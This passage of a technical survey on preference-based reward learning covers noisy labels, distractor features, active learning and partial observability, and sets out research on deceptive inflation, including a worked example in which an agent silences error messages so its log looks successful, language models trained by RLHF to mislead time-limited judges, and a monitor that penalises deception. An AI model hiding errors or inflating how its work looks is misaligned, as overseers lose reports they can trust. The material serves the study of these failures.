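| On pairs the reward model scores most alike | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that are alike in both ways | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

The collapse at 40% seems to come from the filter more than from the labels. With PEBBLE, which has no filter, the policies in the last two rows scored 188 and 280, compared with 234 for random mistakes. When the reward model predicts close to 50% for both answers, a wrong label does not stand out, so the filter is unlikely to catch it. The simulated judge is also a harsher test than an unsure person, because it always gives the wrong answer on the closest pairs, whereas a person who guessed would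 be right half the time.

The results also vary a lot by task. In Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the robot scored 360 with mistakes on similar pairs at a 40% error rate, compared with 120 with random mistakes. Across three tasks, structured mistakes led to a lower average score than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons at an error rate of 10%, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%. One judge in this count combined torque differences with close scores, and Li and colleagues tried several mixes of the two before choosing one for each task and error rate. Its mistakes led to lower scores than random ones in all 12 of its comparisons, but the search for a mix makes this weaker evidence. Without this judge, structured mistakes led to lower scores in 53 of 84 comparisons overall.

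They measured only the policy's true reward, so the experiment can't show whether the lost performance came from weight on distractors.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, made similar mistakes when Li and colleagues used them as judges. In CartPole, where the goal is to keep a pole upright on a cart, the smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on pairs of similar images. The policy trained on its labels still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. Errors on pairs where the poles are about equally upright do little harm if the labels are right for clearly different pairs. None of the models led to a successful policy in a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal.

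In Walker, discarding doubtful pairs helped when the mistakes fell on similar attempts. When the method was given the error rate and dropped that share of the most similar pairs, it did better than with its own filter alone, because those pairs were the most likely to be mislabelled. Removing similar pairs did harm in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, where the program had ordered them correctly. A designer therefore needs to know how reliable the judge is on similar pairs to tell whether dropping them would help.

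### Larger networks

The abstract of the paper's second version lists larger model capacity among the factors that worsen reward misidentification. The final version's abstract lists distractors, noisy preferences and partial observability, but not capacity.

The change matches the data, which show no consistent effect of network size. On the smallest dataset, larger networks led to worse policies. On the largest dataset, the policy in Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while the policy in Reacher improved at first and then became worse than with the smallest network. The harm on small datasets could be ordinary overfitting, since Tien and colleagues report that validation accuracy tended to agree with the policy's performance there.

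In one comparison, a larger network looked slightly better on the recordings and much worse on the policy's states:

| EPIC distance to the true reward | Two layers (128 and 64 units) | Three layers (256 units each) |
|---|---|---|
| States from the recordings | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| States from policy training | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network's reward correlated slightly better with the true reward on the recordings (0.91, against 0.89 for the smaller network) but worse on the policy's states (0, against 0.28). This reversal is much larger than the one for noisy labels and shows that extra capacity can make a learned reward less accurate outside its training data. But both networks did poorly on the policy's states, and the Feeding policies show that extra capacity doesn't always have this effect.

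Some evidence also suggests that network size explains the gap between the two success rates in Feeding, 60.3% and 97.3%. The divergence reported for the better reward, 4.732, also appears in the comparison of network sizes, apparently for the larger network, which has three layers of 256 units. The main experiment used the smaller network. If this reading is right, the larger network eliminated most of the failures without any change to the inputs or the labels.

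### Several conditions at once

In Itch Scratching, no amount of data or capacity that Tien and colleagues tried was enough. A step counts as a scratch only if contact, movement and limited force come together. With $p$ for the tool's position, $p'$ for the previous point of contact, $g$ for the itch and $F$ for the force,

$$\text{scratched}=1\quad\text{if}\quad \lVert p-g\rVert<\epsilon_g,\quad \lVert p-p'\rVert>\delta\quad\text{and}\quad F\le F_{\max}$$

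and otherwise it is 0. Here $\epsilon_g$ is the largest distance from the itch that counts as touching it.

The reward model received the current and previous positions and forces, so in principle it could compute this. But the correct reward must be high near the itch and fall off on every side, and it must be low when the tool stays still and rise with movement in either direction. Each of these patterns also matters only while the other conditions hold. A reward that rises or falls steadily with each input can't capture any of this. Yet the saliency maps showed that the model had learned roughly such a reward, with gradients that stayed almost constant through the attempt. Its test accuracy was still 92.8%, probably because good attempts differ from mostly random ones in many simpler ways.

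Removing the distractors also failed to produce a policy that scratched, even though the labels were correct and the inputs complete. When Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, performance improved greatly. The rest of the training procedure was therefore adequate, and the reward model had trouble learning which combination of inputs indicated a scratch. Adding such an input has limited use as a remedy, because a designer who can write it has already written the hardest part of the true reward.

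The labels also make the combination hard to learn because each one compares two whole attempts and doesn't directly show which steps were scratches. The reward model has to infer that from the totals, but it can predict the label more easily from the position of the arm or a steady movement towards it.

### A penalty for leaving the recordings

Misidentified rewards often lead the policy away from the recorded behaviour, so an obvious remedy is to charge the policy for going there. Tien and colleagues did this with the kind of discriminator they used to measure KL divergence. They trained it beforehand on the recordings and on the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward, then subtracted its output $\ell$:

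$$r'(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,\ell(s,a)$$

Tien and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for $\lambda$. None helped, and performance became even worse. They concluded that the policy had exploited the penalty as well as the reward.

The discriminator is also a fitted network, and Tien and colleagues did not update it while the new policy trained. It had learned to recognize how the old policy left the recorded range, for instance by spinning, but its output for other unfamiliar behaviour could be anything. If that output is strongly negative for some behaviour, the penalty becomes a bonus. Updating the discriminator along with the policy would correct such errors as they appear, but the researchers did not test this.

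Even a perfect discriminator would have a drawback here, because most of the recorded attempts contain many random actions. A strong enough penalty would make the policy resemble this mixture of good and bad attempts, so keeping the policy close enough to the recordings to be safe might also prevent it from behaving well.

### New comparisons on the current policy

Tien and colleagues tried to correct the reward where it matters most by labelling the policy's current behaviour. They first fitted a reward model to the original recordings and trained a policy on it. In each of 50 rounds, they then recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared these with one another and with the original attempts, and trained both the reward model and the policy a little further. By the end, test error was very low but the policy was still poor.

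A shortage of new labels doesn't seem to explain the failure. If training started with the largest dataset, each round added 3,285 comparisons, and the new comparisons outnumbered the original ones after 16 rounds. But nearly all of the new comparisons paired a new attempt with an old recording, and only 45 per round paired two current attempts. When a spinning arm loses to almost every recording, the reward model learns that spinning is bad but may learn little about how to do better.

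Other experiments have had more success with comparisons gathered during training. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, for example, played endless volleys because all its comparisons were gathered at the start. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE scored 864 out of a possible 1,000 in Walker with only 1,000 comparisons, even though 10% of the labels were wrong.

Several differences in design could account for this. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores widely without any labels, so the early comparisons cover varied behaviour instead of attempts by a policy already trained on a bad reward. PEBBLE also trains its reward model on the current policy's behaviour from the start, while Tien and colleagues kept adjusting a reward that had already gone wrong. The comparisons in Walker cover clips that appear to be 50 steps long, which gives the reward model more precise information than comparisons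 of whole attempts. Walking or running may also be easier to learn from comparisons than feeding a patient. None of these experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them explains the poor result after 50 rounds.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can also choose its comparisons, which is called active learning. In the two-input example, a correlation of 0.99 meant that estimating the distractor's weight took about 50 times as many comparisons. A learner that can pick pairs in which food and elbow bend vary independently would not need the extra comparisons. This works only if the pool contains such pairs. For example, if the spoon never goes past the mouth in any recording, comparing the recordings cannot teach the learner that going past the mouth is wrong.

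*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tested active learning on a fixed set of recordings that included a deliberately misleading input. In three of its tasks, an agent walks across a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Calm water predicts success because successful agents stop at the goal, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

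The paper's method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank would provide the most information about the reward network's weights, then asks the judge to place it in a growing ranked list. The judge may declare two recordings equally good. Each placement implies a comparison with every other recording on the list, so a few answers produce many labels. On a grid with lava, IMPEC's average true score was 17.7, versus 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of questions. The difference came mainly from how many of the five runs learned to reward the wrong thing. The statistical evidence is weak, with p-values of up to 0.1.

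Choosing informative pairs was not enough on its own. On an empty grid, a standard active method that picks one pair at a time scored 7.3, below the 12.9 of ordinary preference learning, while IMPEC scored 18.1. A full ranking isn't enough either, since Tien and colleagues' comparisons already amounted to a full ranking. The ties may have helped, because a tie between two recordings with different ripples is direct evidence that ripples don't matter, but the main results don't separate the effect of ties from that of the rest of the method.

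*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) suggests that standard active methods waste questions partly because they try to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters, even though many parameter values lead to the same behaviour. The paper proposes choosing questions by what they reveal about the behaviour instead, such as how the true reward would rank trajectories. A learner using this standard would ask few questions about an uncertain weight on a joint angle that can hardly move, but many about a small uncertain weight on angular velocity.

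*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead uses outside knowledge about the features to guide the questions. The learner starts with demonstrations of a robot arm carrying an object, in which the teacher attended to some features and neglected others. It keeps its estimates for the features that the teacher demonstrated well and discards those for the neglected ones. It also keeps weights close to zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. Since the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the most informative questions are pairs of trajectories that differ in them.

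In simulation, this method recovered 13.0% more true reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Holding only the irrelevant weights near zero helped less, which means that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates for features that do matter. In a study with 12 people, the method also recovered more reward, as did telling people which feature to attend to.

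That instruction had a drawback in simulation. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked early and then declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. If the robot asks only about its distance from a person, it can learn that more distance is better, but not how much closer to a laptop it should move to gain that distance.

These gains came under easier conditions than those in Reacher and Feeding. Merker and colleagues used a reward that was linear in a short list of suitable features, including distances, so their learner could not have made the mistake with the signed position of the spoon. They also scored each learned reward by the 20 trajectories it ranked highest in a fixed test set of about 10,000. Training a policy for a million steps can search much more widely for behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. Their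 results show that well-chosen questions lead to good weights quickly, but not whether those weights would still produce good behaviour when used to train a policy.

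## Feedback from people who see only part of the state

Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model but not from the judge, so the judge's labels were still correct. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, analyzes what happens when the judge sees only part of the state. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's judgments and trains a policy on that reward.

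### How appearances become the reward

Let $G(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$, meaning its total true reward. The judge does not see $\tau$ itself, only an observation $o$, such as a log file. From this the judge forms a belief $B(\tau\mid o)$, a probability for each trajectory that might have produced the log, and values the log at the average return under that belief:

$$V(o)=\sum_\tau B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

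The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these expected returns in place of the actual ones:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,[V(o)-V(o')]\big)$$

A standard method assumes that the judge saw everything, so it looks for a return function $\hat G$ that makes $\sigma(\beta[\hat G(\tau)-\hat G(\tau')])$ match the recorded choices. Suppose that each trajectory always produces the same observation, $O(\tau)$. With unlimited comparisons the two probabilities become equal, and because $\sigma$ never takes the same value twice, the differences inside it must be equal too:

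$$\hat G(\tau)-\hat G(\tau')=V(O(\tau))-V(O(\tau'))$$

Up to a constant, the learned return is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=V(O(\tau))$, which measures how good the trajectory looks to the judge. A policy trained on it maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return $J$.

The reward model in this derivation already receives the whole trajectory, including everything hidden from the judge, but it is fitting the wrong target. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the error, because the held-out labels come from the same judge.

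The assumptions idealize the judge, who computes expected returns exactly and whose only errors come from their beliefs and the usual randomness of choice. Lang, Foote and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The judge can overestimate a trajectory or underestimate it:

$$E^+(\tau)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max(0,\;G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

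Averaging these errors over the trajectories of a policy $\pi$ gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang, Foote and colleagues define two failures by comparing $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the truly optimal one.

*Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better than the reference and that the judge overestimates it more:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad \bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

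*Overjustification* means that the policy is worse than the reference and that the judge underestimates it less:

$$J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad \bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy has given up true reward to make a good impression. A doctoral student does the same by spending a whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

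Theorem 4.5 in the paper concerns a policy that is optimal by appearances but not in truth. If the truly optimal policy is not also optimal by appearances, the first policy must show at least one of the two failures relative to it. The proof is short. Since $G_{\text{obs}}-G=E^+-E^-$, every policy satisfies

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best to the evaluators has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal policy. This is possible only if its $\bar E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $\bar E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

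### The software installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The judge reads only a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. With that command, the log still shows a successful install, but if the install fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

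Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed install subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hid the error. The judge's suspicion is the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure when the log has no message about CUDA. The table shows how good each option is and how good it looks to the judge, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Option | True return | Apparent return, 10% suspicion | 50% suspicion | 90% suspicion |
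|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, errors hidden | −3.4 | 1.5 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the install works half the time, the agent should attempt it and log any errors. But if the judge trusts a log with no CUDA message, hiding errors looks better than logging them, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors stops looking better only when the judge's suspicion of hidden errors exceeds 5/6, about 83%.

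Making the judge more suspicious doesn't help when the install works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after the drivers, but no level of suspicion leads to that policy. When suspicion is below 83%, the agent hides its errors. Above 83%, it attempts an install that will probably fail and logs the failure, which shows the judge that it has hidden nothing. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Stopping never looks better to the judge than a hidden install, because a hidden install either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping.

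In a second example, an agent installs Python, which adds 1 to its return, and can then try to install the NumPy library. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The normal command prints nothing when it succeeds. A verbose option instead prints a long log, which subtracts 1 because the judge dislikes it. If NumPy installs half the time, the true average returns are 3.0 for the quiet install, 2.5 for the verbose one and 1.0 for stopping after Python. A judge who sees no output and thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy was installed values these options at 0.75, 2.5 and 1.5 on average, so the agent chooses the verbose install. If the judge thinks the chance is 90%, the values become 2.75, 2.5 and 5.5, so the agent stops after Python because the judge will probably assume NumPy is installed.

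Lang, Foote and colleagues trained reward functions on simulated choices across a range of beliefs and penalties. The behaviour changed exactly where the formulas predicted in the CUDA example, but in the NumPy example four settings produced verbose logging where the formulas predicted stopping. This is possibly because the learner gave each state a fixed reward, and no set of fixed rewards reproduces this judge's valuations. To the judge, installing Python appears to be worth 1 when the log shows that NumPy failed, but more than 1 when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

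A judge who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If the agent always hid errors, the judge would treat every missing CUDA message as a failure and value the hidden install at its true 3.0. But the learned reward applies the same fixed belief to every policy considered during training. Suppose CUDA installs 10% of the time and the judge correctly believes the agent always stops. The judge would then value stopping at 1.0 and a hidden install at 2.0, so further training would move the agent away from the best policy.

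### Judges with little time or the wrong expectations

People can miss what happened even when nobody hides it from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people with limited time to judge whether a language model's answers and programs were correct, and compared the verdicts before and after RLHF. On question answering, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the model was trained with a reward for that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward.

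The training made wrong outputs more convincing without making the model better at the task, and on question answering the judges more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, with the untrained model as the reference. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues optimized a model for the correct reward instead, it misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the errors in the learned reward seem to be responsible. But the comparison doesn't test the thresholds in the installation example, because it didn't vary how much the judges could see, and they lacked time or skill rather than access to a log.

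Judges sometimes lack information that even a complete log of the agent's actions wouldn't contain. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a judge who prefers a risky route because they believe the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent turns out to be less capable, this preference can lead to disaster. A study with human participants confirmed that beliefs about an agent's abilities affect which behaviour people prefer. *RLHS* (2025) deals with judges who mispredict what an AI system's advice will lead to after the conversation ends.

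### What the choices leave open

Suppose that a designer knows exactly what the judge sees and believes. The designer can then put the belief $B$ into the formula for the judge's choices and search for the true returns behind them. Theorem 5.2 in *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes what even unlimited comparisons leave undetermined. Another return function $\tilde G$ produces exactly the same choices if and only if

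$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

The constant $c$ does not affect which policy is best. The kernel, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that averages zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge observes. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every change that could come from assigning rewards to individual states. The changes that belong to both sets form a linear subspace, which Lang, Foote and colleagues call the ambiguity.

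Two states are enough to show it. In the CUDA example, a successful install leaves the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. Suppose the judge who reads this log believes with 80% probability that error messages were on. The choices then reveal only the weighted average of the two rewards:

$$0.8\,R_{\text{on}}+0.2\,R_{\text{off}}=10$$

The true rewards are 10 and 10, but 5 and 30 give the same average, as does any pair of the form $(10-t,\;10+4t)$. These pairs lie on a line whose direction is the ambiguity. A policy trained on rewards of 5 and 30 would turn off the error messages even though the designer had described the judge's belief perfectly.

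A second kind of log could remove this ambiguity. If this log left the judge only 40% sure that error messages had been on, it would give the equation $0.4R_{\text{on}}+0.6R_{\text{off}}=10$, and the only solution to both equations is $R_{\text{on}}=R_{\text{off}}=10$. More comparisons of the original log would repeat the first equation.

Other logs that contain the same states can also remove the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, the judge can't tell a silent success from stopping after Python. But unambiguous logs already determine the value of every other state, so the only unknown is $R$, the reward for a silent NumPy install. If the judge assigns a 10% probability to a silent success and values the log at 1.5, then $1+0.1R=1.5$, so $R=5$.

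### Correcting for the judge's view

Lang, Foote and colleagues tested the correction on both examples. A program supplied the exact choice probabilities of a judge with known beliefs for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories. One learner assumed the judge saw everything, while the other used the judge's actual beliefs. The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward. Each test produced the same policy in all ten runs.

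| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief | Standard method | Belief modelled | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stop | Quiet install | Quiet install |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Verbose install | Quiet install | Quiet install |

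The standard method failed in all four settings, and modelling the judge's belief corrected three of them. In the CUDA example the choices do not determine the rewards, so the researchers attribute the one success there to luck. The theorem predicts both NumPy results. They show that the correction works when there is no ambiguity, in a world with a few states where the designer knows the judge's beliefs exactly.

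### When nobody knows the judge's beliefs

The main objection is to that last condition. Lang, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs differ and that nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible history of a complicated system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that designers have to specify the belief states by hand, and that these do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

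One reply is that the designer need not know the judge's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed belief is small, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it (Theorem 5.4). However, the constant can be large when the judge's opinion of a log hardly depends on the hidden fact. In the NumPy example, say the judge again gives a silent success a probability of 10%, but the designer assumes a probability $d$. The designer then infers a reward of $0.5/d$ for NumPy. If $d$ is 20%, this is 2.5 instead of 5, and the agent goes back to verbose logging. It chooses the quiet install only if $d$ is at most 12.5%. If the judge's true figure is 90%, the inferred reward is $4.5/d$, which is at least 4.5, so the agent chooses the quiet install whatever the designer assumes.

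A more ambitious reply comes from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, who model beliefs about features instead of whole histories. In an early robotics experiment, for example, judges watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. A designer who knows about this illusion can credit the judge's approval to grasping, which is what the judge thought was happening. Let $R_k$ be the value that the judge places on feature $k$, $\lambda_k(\tau)$ the amount of it in the trajectory, and $\epsilon_k(o)$ the amount that the judge believes is there. The judge's score and the true return are then

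$$V(o)=\sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,R_k,\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_k\lambda_k(\tau)\,R_k$$

The designer uses the scores to find the values $R_k$ and then applies those values to the features that are really present.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a judge of computer code who overlooks a security flaw. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the judge gives the flawed program 3 points because it works. If the judge never notices a flaw in any program, the scores don't show how much flaws matter, and a learned reward could even favour them. But if the judge notices a flaw in another working program and gives it −1, a flaw must be worth −4, and the first program's true value is $3-4=-1$. The judge can keep misreading the first program, as long as the designer knows what the judge believed about it. In general, the method works if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that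 the judge has perceived. The judge therefore has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

This still requires the designer to know the judge's features and what the judge perceives. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model works if it can reproduce every return function and every set of scores that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity. These requirements are in tension, because a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest taking the features from the internal activations of a large pretrained network. To model the judge's beliefs, a designer could prompt the same network to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments.

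The proposal is simpler when the judge's observations are only missing information. The designer fits the reward model on those observations alone, then applies it to complete trajectories. In the CUDA example, the reward model would learn from the logs that errors are bad, and might then penalize an error that the agent had discarded. Having fewer inputs would help during fitting. But to penalize the discarded error, the reward model would have to treat it like a logged one, and nobody has shown that it would.

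Li, Liu and colleagues avoid modelling beliefs. In their method, a second language model, the monitor, reads the agent's complete record and reports any deception. A verifier checks the report, and the agent loses reward if the report is correct. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and 10% suspicion, the apparent return is 5.7 for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them, so an average penalty above 2.2 would make hiding them the worse choice. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that deception disappears in equilibrium if the penalties outweigh what the agent gains from it and the verifier's errors are small enough to leave the best report ranked first.

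In tests on small language models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing. It also raised success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and by 39.8% in a shopping task. These gains depend on a monitor that can read the full record, so the method fills in what the judge missed. It doesn't prevent overjustification, because a verbose NumPy log contains nothing false. A perfect verifier would impose no penalty, and a judge who distrusts logs with little output would keep rewarding verbose ones.

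## Planted correlations that are later removed or reversed

Researchers can test whether a reward model relies on a distractor by planting a correlation. They build training comparisons in which the distractor tracks the cause of the preferences, fit one reward model, and test it on new pairs that keep the correlation, remove it or reverse it. The model and the true reward stay the same, so changes in accuracy come from the distractor. Langosco and colleagues used the same design for policies when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Deleting the distractor instead requires fitting a second reward model with fewer inputs, which may differ from the first in more than its reliance on the distractor. Deletion also works only if the distractor has its own input, which it doesn't in an image or a text.

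Removal and reversal measure different things. Suppose a learned reward gives food a weight of 1 and elbow bend a weight of $w$, and that elbow bend always equalled food in training. If the correlation stays, the reward is $(1+w)c$, where $c$ is the food. If it reverses, the reward is $(1-w)c$. If it disappears, the reward is $c+wz$, where $z$ is independent of $c$ and has the same variance. For Gaussian quantities, this gives the following accuracies:

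| Weight on elbow bend | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 69% | 0% |

In this extreme case, reversal shows only which weight is larger, and it does not detect a weight of 0.4 that removal would reveal. With a weaker correlation or a noisy food sensor, accuracy under reversal falls gradually. Accuracy well below 50% after reversal clearly indicates causal confusion, because a model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%.

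### Colour that tracks size

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* applies this design to a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The arm has to pick up, place, push or pull the larger cube. In training, the larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks. Each preferred clip shows the arm handling the larger cube, and each rejected clip shows it handling the smaller one. The researchers swap the colours for the test.

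The table shows results, averaged over three seeds, for reward models that received camera images and were trained on 500 comparisons per task. The last two rows show versions of the paper's own method, ReCouPLe, which also uses a stated reason for each preference.

| Reward model | Before swap, average | Pick, after swap | Push, after | Place, after | Pull, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 95.3% | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
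| One model for all four tasks | 96.4% | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| One model, reasons as an extra loss | 96.5% | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equality version | 99.3% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality version | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

In the pulling task, the separate model made no errors before the swap. After the swap, it ranked the clip with the smaller cube higher about 95% of the time. More comparisons from the same task couldn't have corrected this, because the larger cube was always red in them.

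Much of the improvement came from combining tasks with opposite colours. Across all four tasks together, red no longer predicts which cube is larger, so a single model trained on them without reasons averaged 71% after the swap, compared with 32% for the separate models. ReCouPLe raised the average to 98.5%.

The gain was much smaller when the reward model received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers. With these inputs, the separate models averaged 81% after the swap, the combined model 86% and the better version of ReCouPLe 88%. But with only two tasks, ReCouPLe scored 88% and the combined model 71%. Size is probably easier to learn when it is given as a separate number, though the experiments with images also used longer clips and fewer comparisons.

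### Splitting the reward along a stated reason

In ReCouPLe, the judge gives a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $g$. A trainable encoder turns the clip $\tau$ into a third vector, $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is $r(\tau)=\phi(\tau)^\top g$.

The method then splits the clip's representation into a part along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

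$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel^\top g$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp^\top g$. If the judge prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$, the two main losses in the equality version are

$$L_{\text{reason}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\parallel(A)-r_\parallel(B)\big),\qquad L_{\text{eq}}=\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2$$

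The first loss makes the part of the reward along the reason predict the choice. The second makes the rest of the reward equal for both clips, so it can't influence the choice.

For example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $g=(0.8,0.6)$, and let the encoder represent the preferred clip as $(2,1)$ and the rejected one as $(1,3)$. The parts along the reason contribute 1.6 and 0.8 to the reward, which favours the preferred clip. The remaining parts contribute 0.6 and 1.8, so the totals are 2.2 and 2.6, and the rejected clip gets the higher reward. Training widens the gap between the parts along the reason and closes the gap between the remaining parts.

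A third loss penalizes the reward when too much of it lies along the reason, which keeps the reward from depending on that direction alone. The inequality version replaces $L_{\text{eq}}$ with a weaker requirement that the gap along the reason exceed the gap in the rest, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward. This version suits data in which the clips differ in several relevant ways and the reasons vary.

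ReCouPLe's advantage depends on the equality loss. In the four-task test with numerical inputs, removing this loss lowered accuracy after the swap from 87.8% to 74.5%, below the 86.4% of the combined model that received no reasons.

Nothing in these losses says that the words "the cube is larger" refer to size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could place redness along the direction of the reason and satisfy every loss. The reason helps because several tasks share it while their colours differ, and the researchers tested colour swaps only with such sets of tasks. The formula also gives

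$$r_\parallel=\frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top g)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

so the influence of a reason depends on how similar the language model considers it to the task description. In the cube tasks both mention the larger cube. A true reason in words that the language model didn't connect with the task would contribute little.

Judges don't have to explain every choice. In the two-task version of picking, accuracy after the swap was 78.3% when only 25% of the comparisons came with reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did. Using sixteen different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%. But a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true. The paper doesn't test reasons given by people, who may not know why they preferred a clip or may name the distractor.

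A harder test used background colour as the distractor and had several possible reasons. After the colours were swapped, separate models scored 23.3% and 11.3% on two tasks, while ReCouPLe's inequality version scored 79.3% and 90.0%.

The researchers also used the rewards from the cube tasks to score a fixed set of recordings, then trained policies on those recordings. With the colours swapped, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the alternatives. The paper plots these success rates without listing them, and describes the advantage as clearest in picking and pulling. Accuracy on pairs doesn't explain the pulling result, because ReCouPLe's two versions were slightly less accurate on that task than the combined model without reasons (86.0% and 86.7%, against 90.7%). Policies trained on fixed recordings also have less opportunity to exploit a bad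 reward than policies that explore freely for a million steps, as in Reacher.

### Why ties reduce the weight on a distractor

Another remedy, which Moya and colleagues call tie training, adds pairs that have equal true reward but different distractors. They choose the winner of each pair by a coin toss and mix these pairs with the ordinary comparisons. The loss function stays the same.

A random label might seem to teach nothing, but wrong predictions change the weights more than right ones. Suppose the learned reward favours one option in a tie by a margin of $m=1$, entirely because of elbow bend. It then gives that option a 73% chance of winning. If the coin agrees, training raises the weight on elbow bend with a force of 0.27. If the coin disagrees, training lowers it with a force of 0.73. On average, the weight falls. The average loss over the two labels is

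$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]=\log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{m}{2}\big)\approx\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

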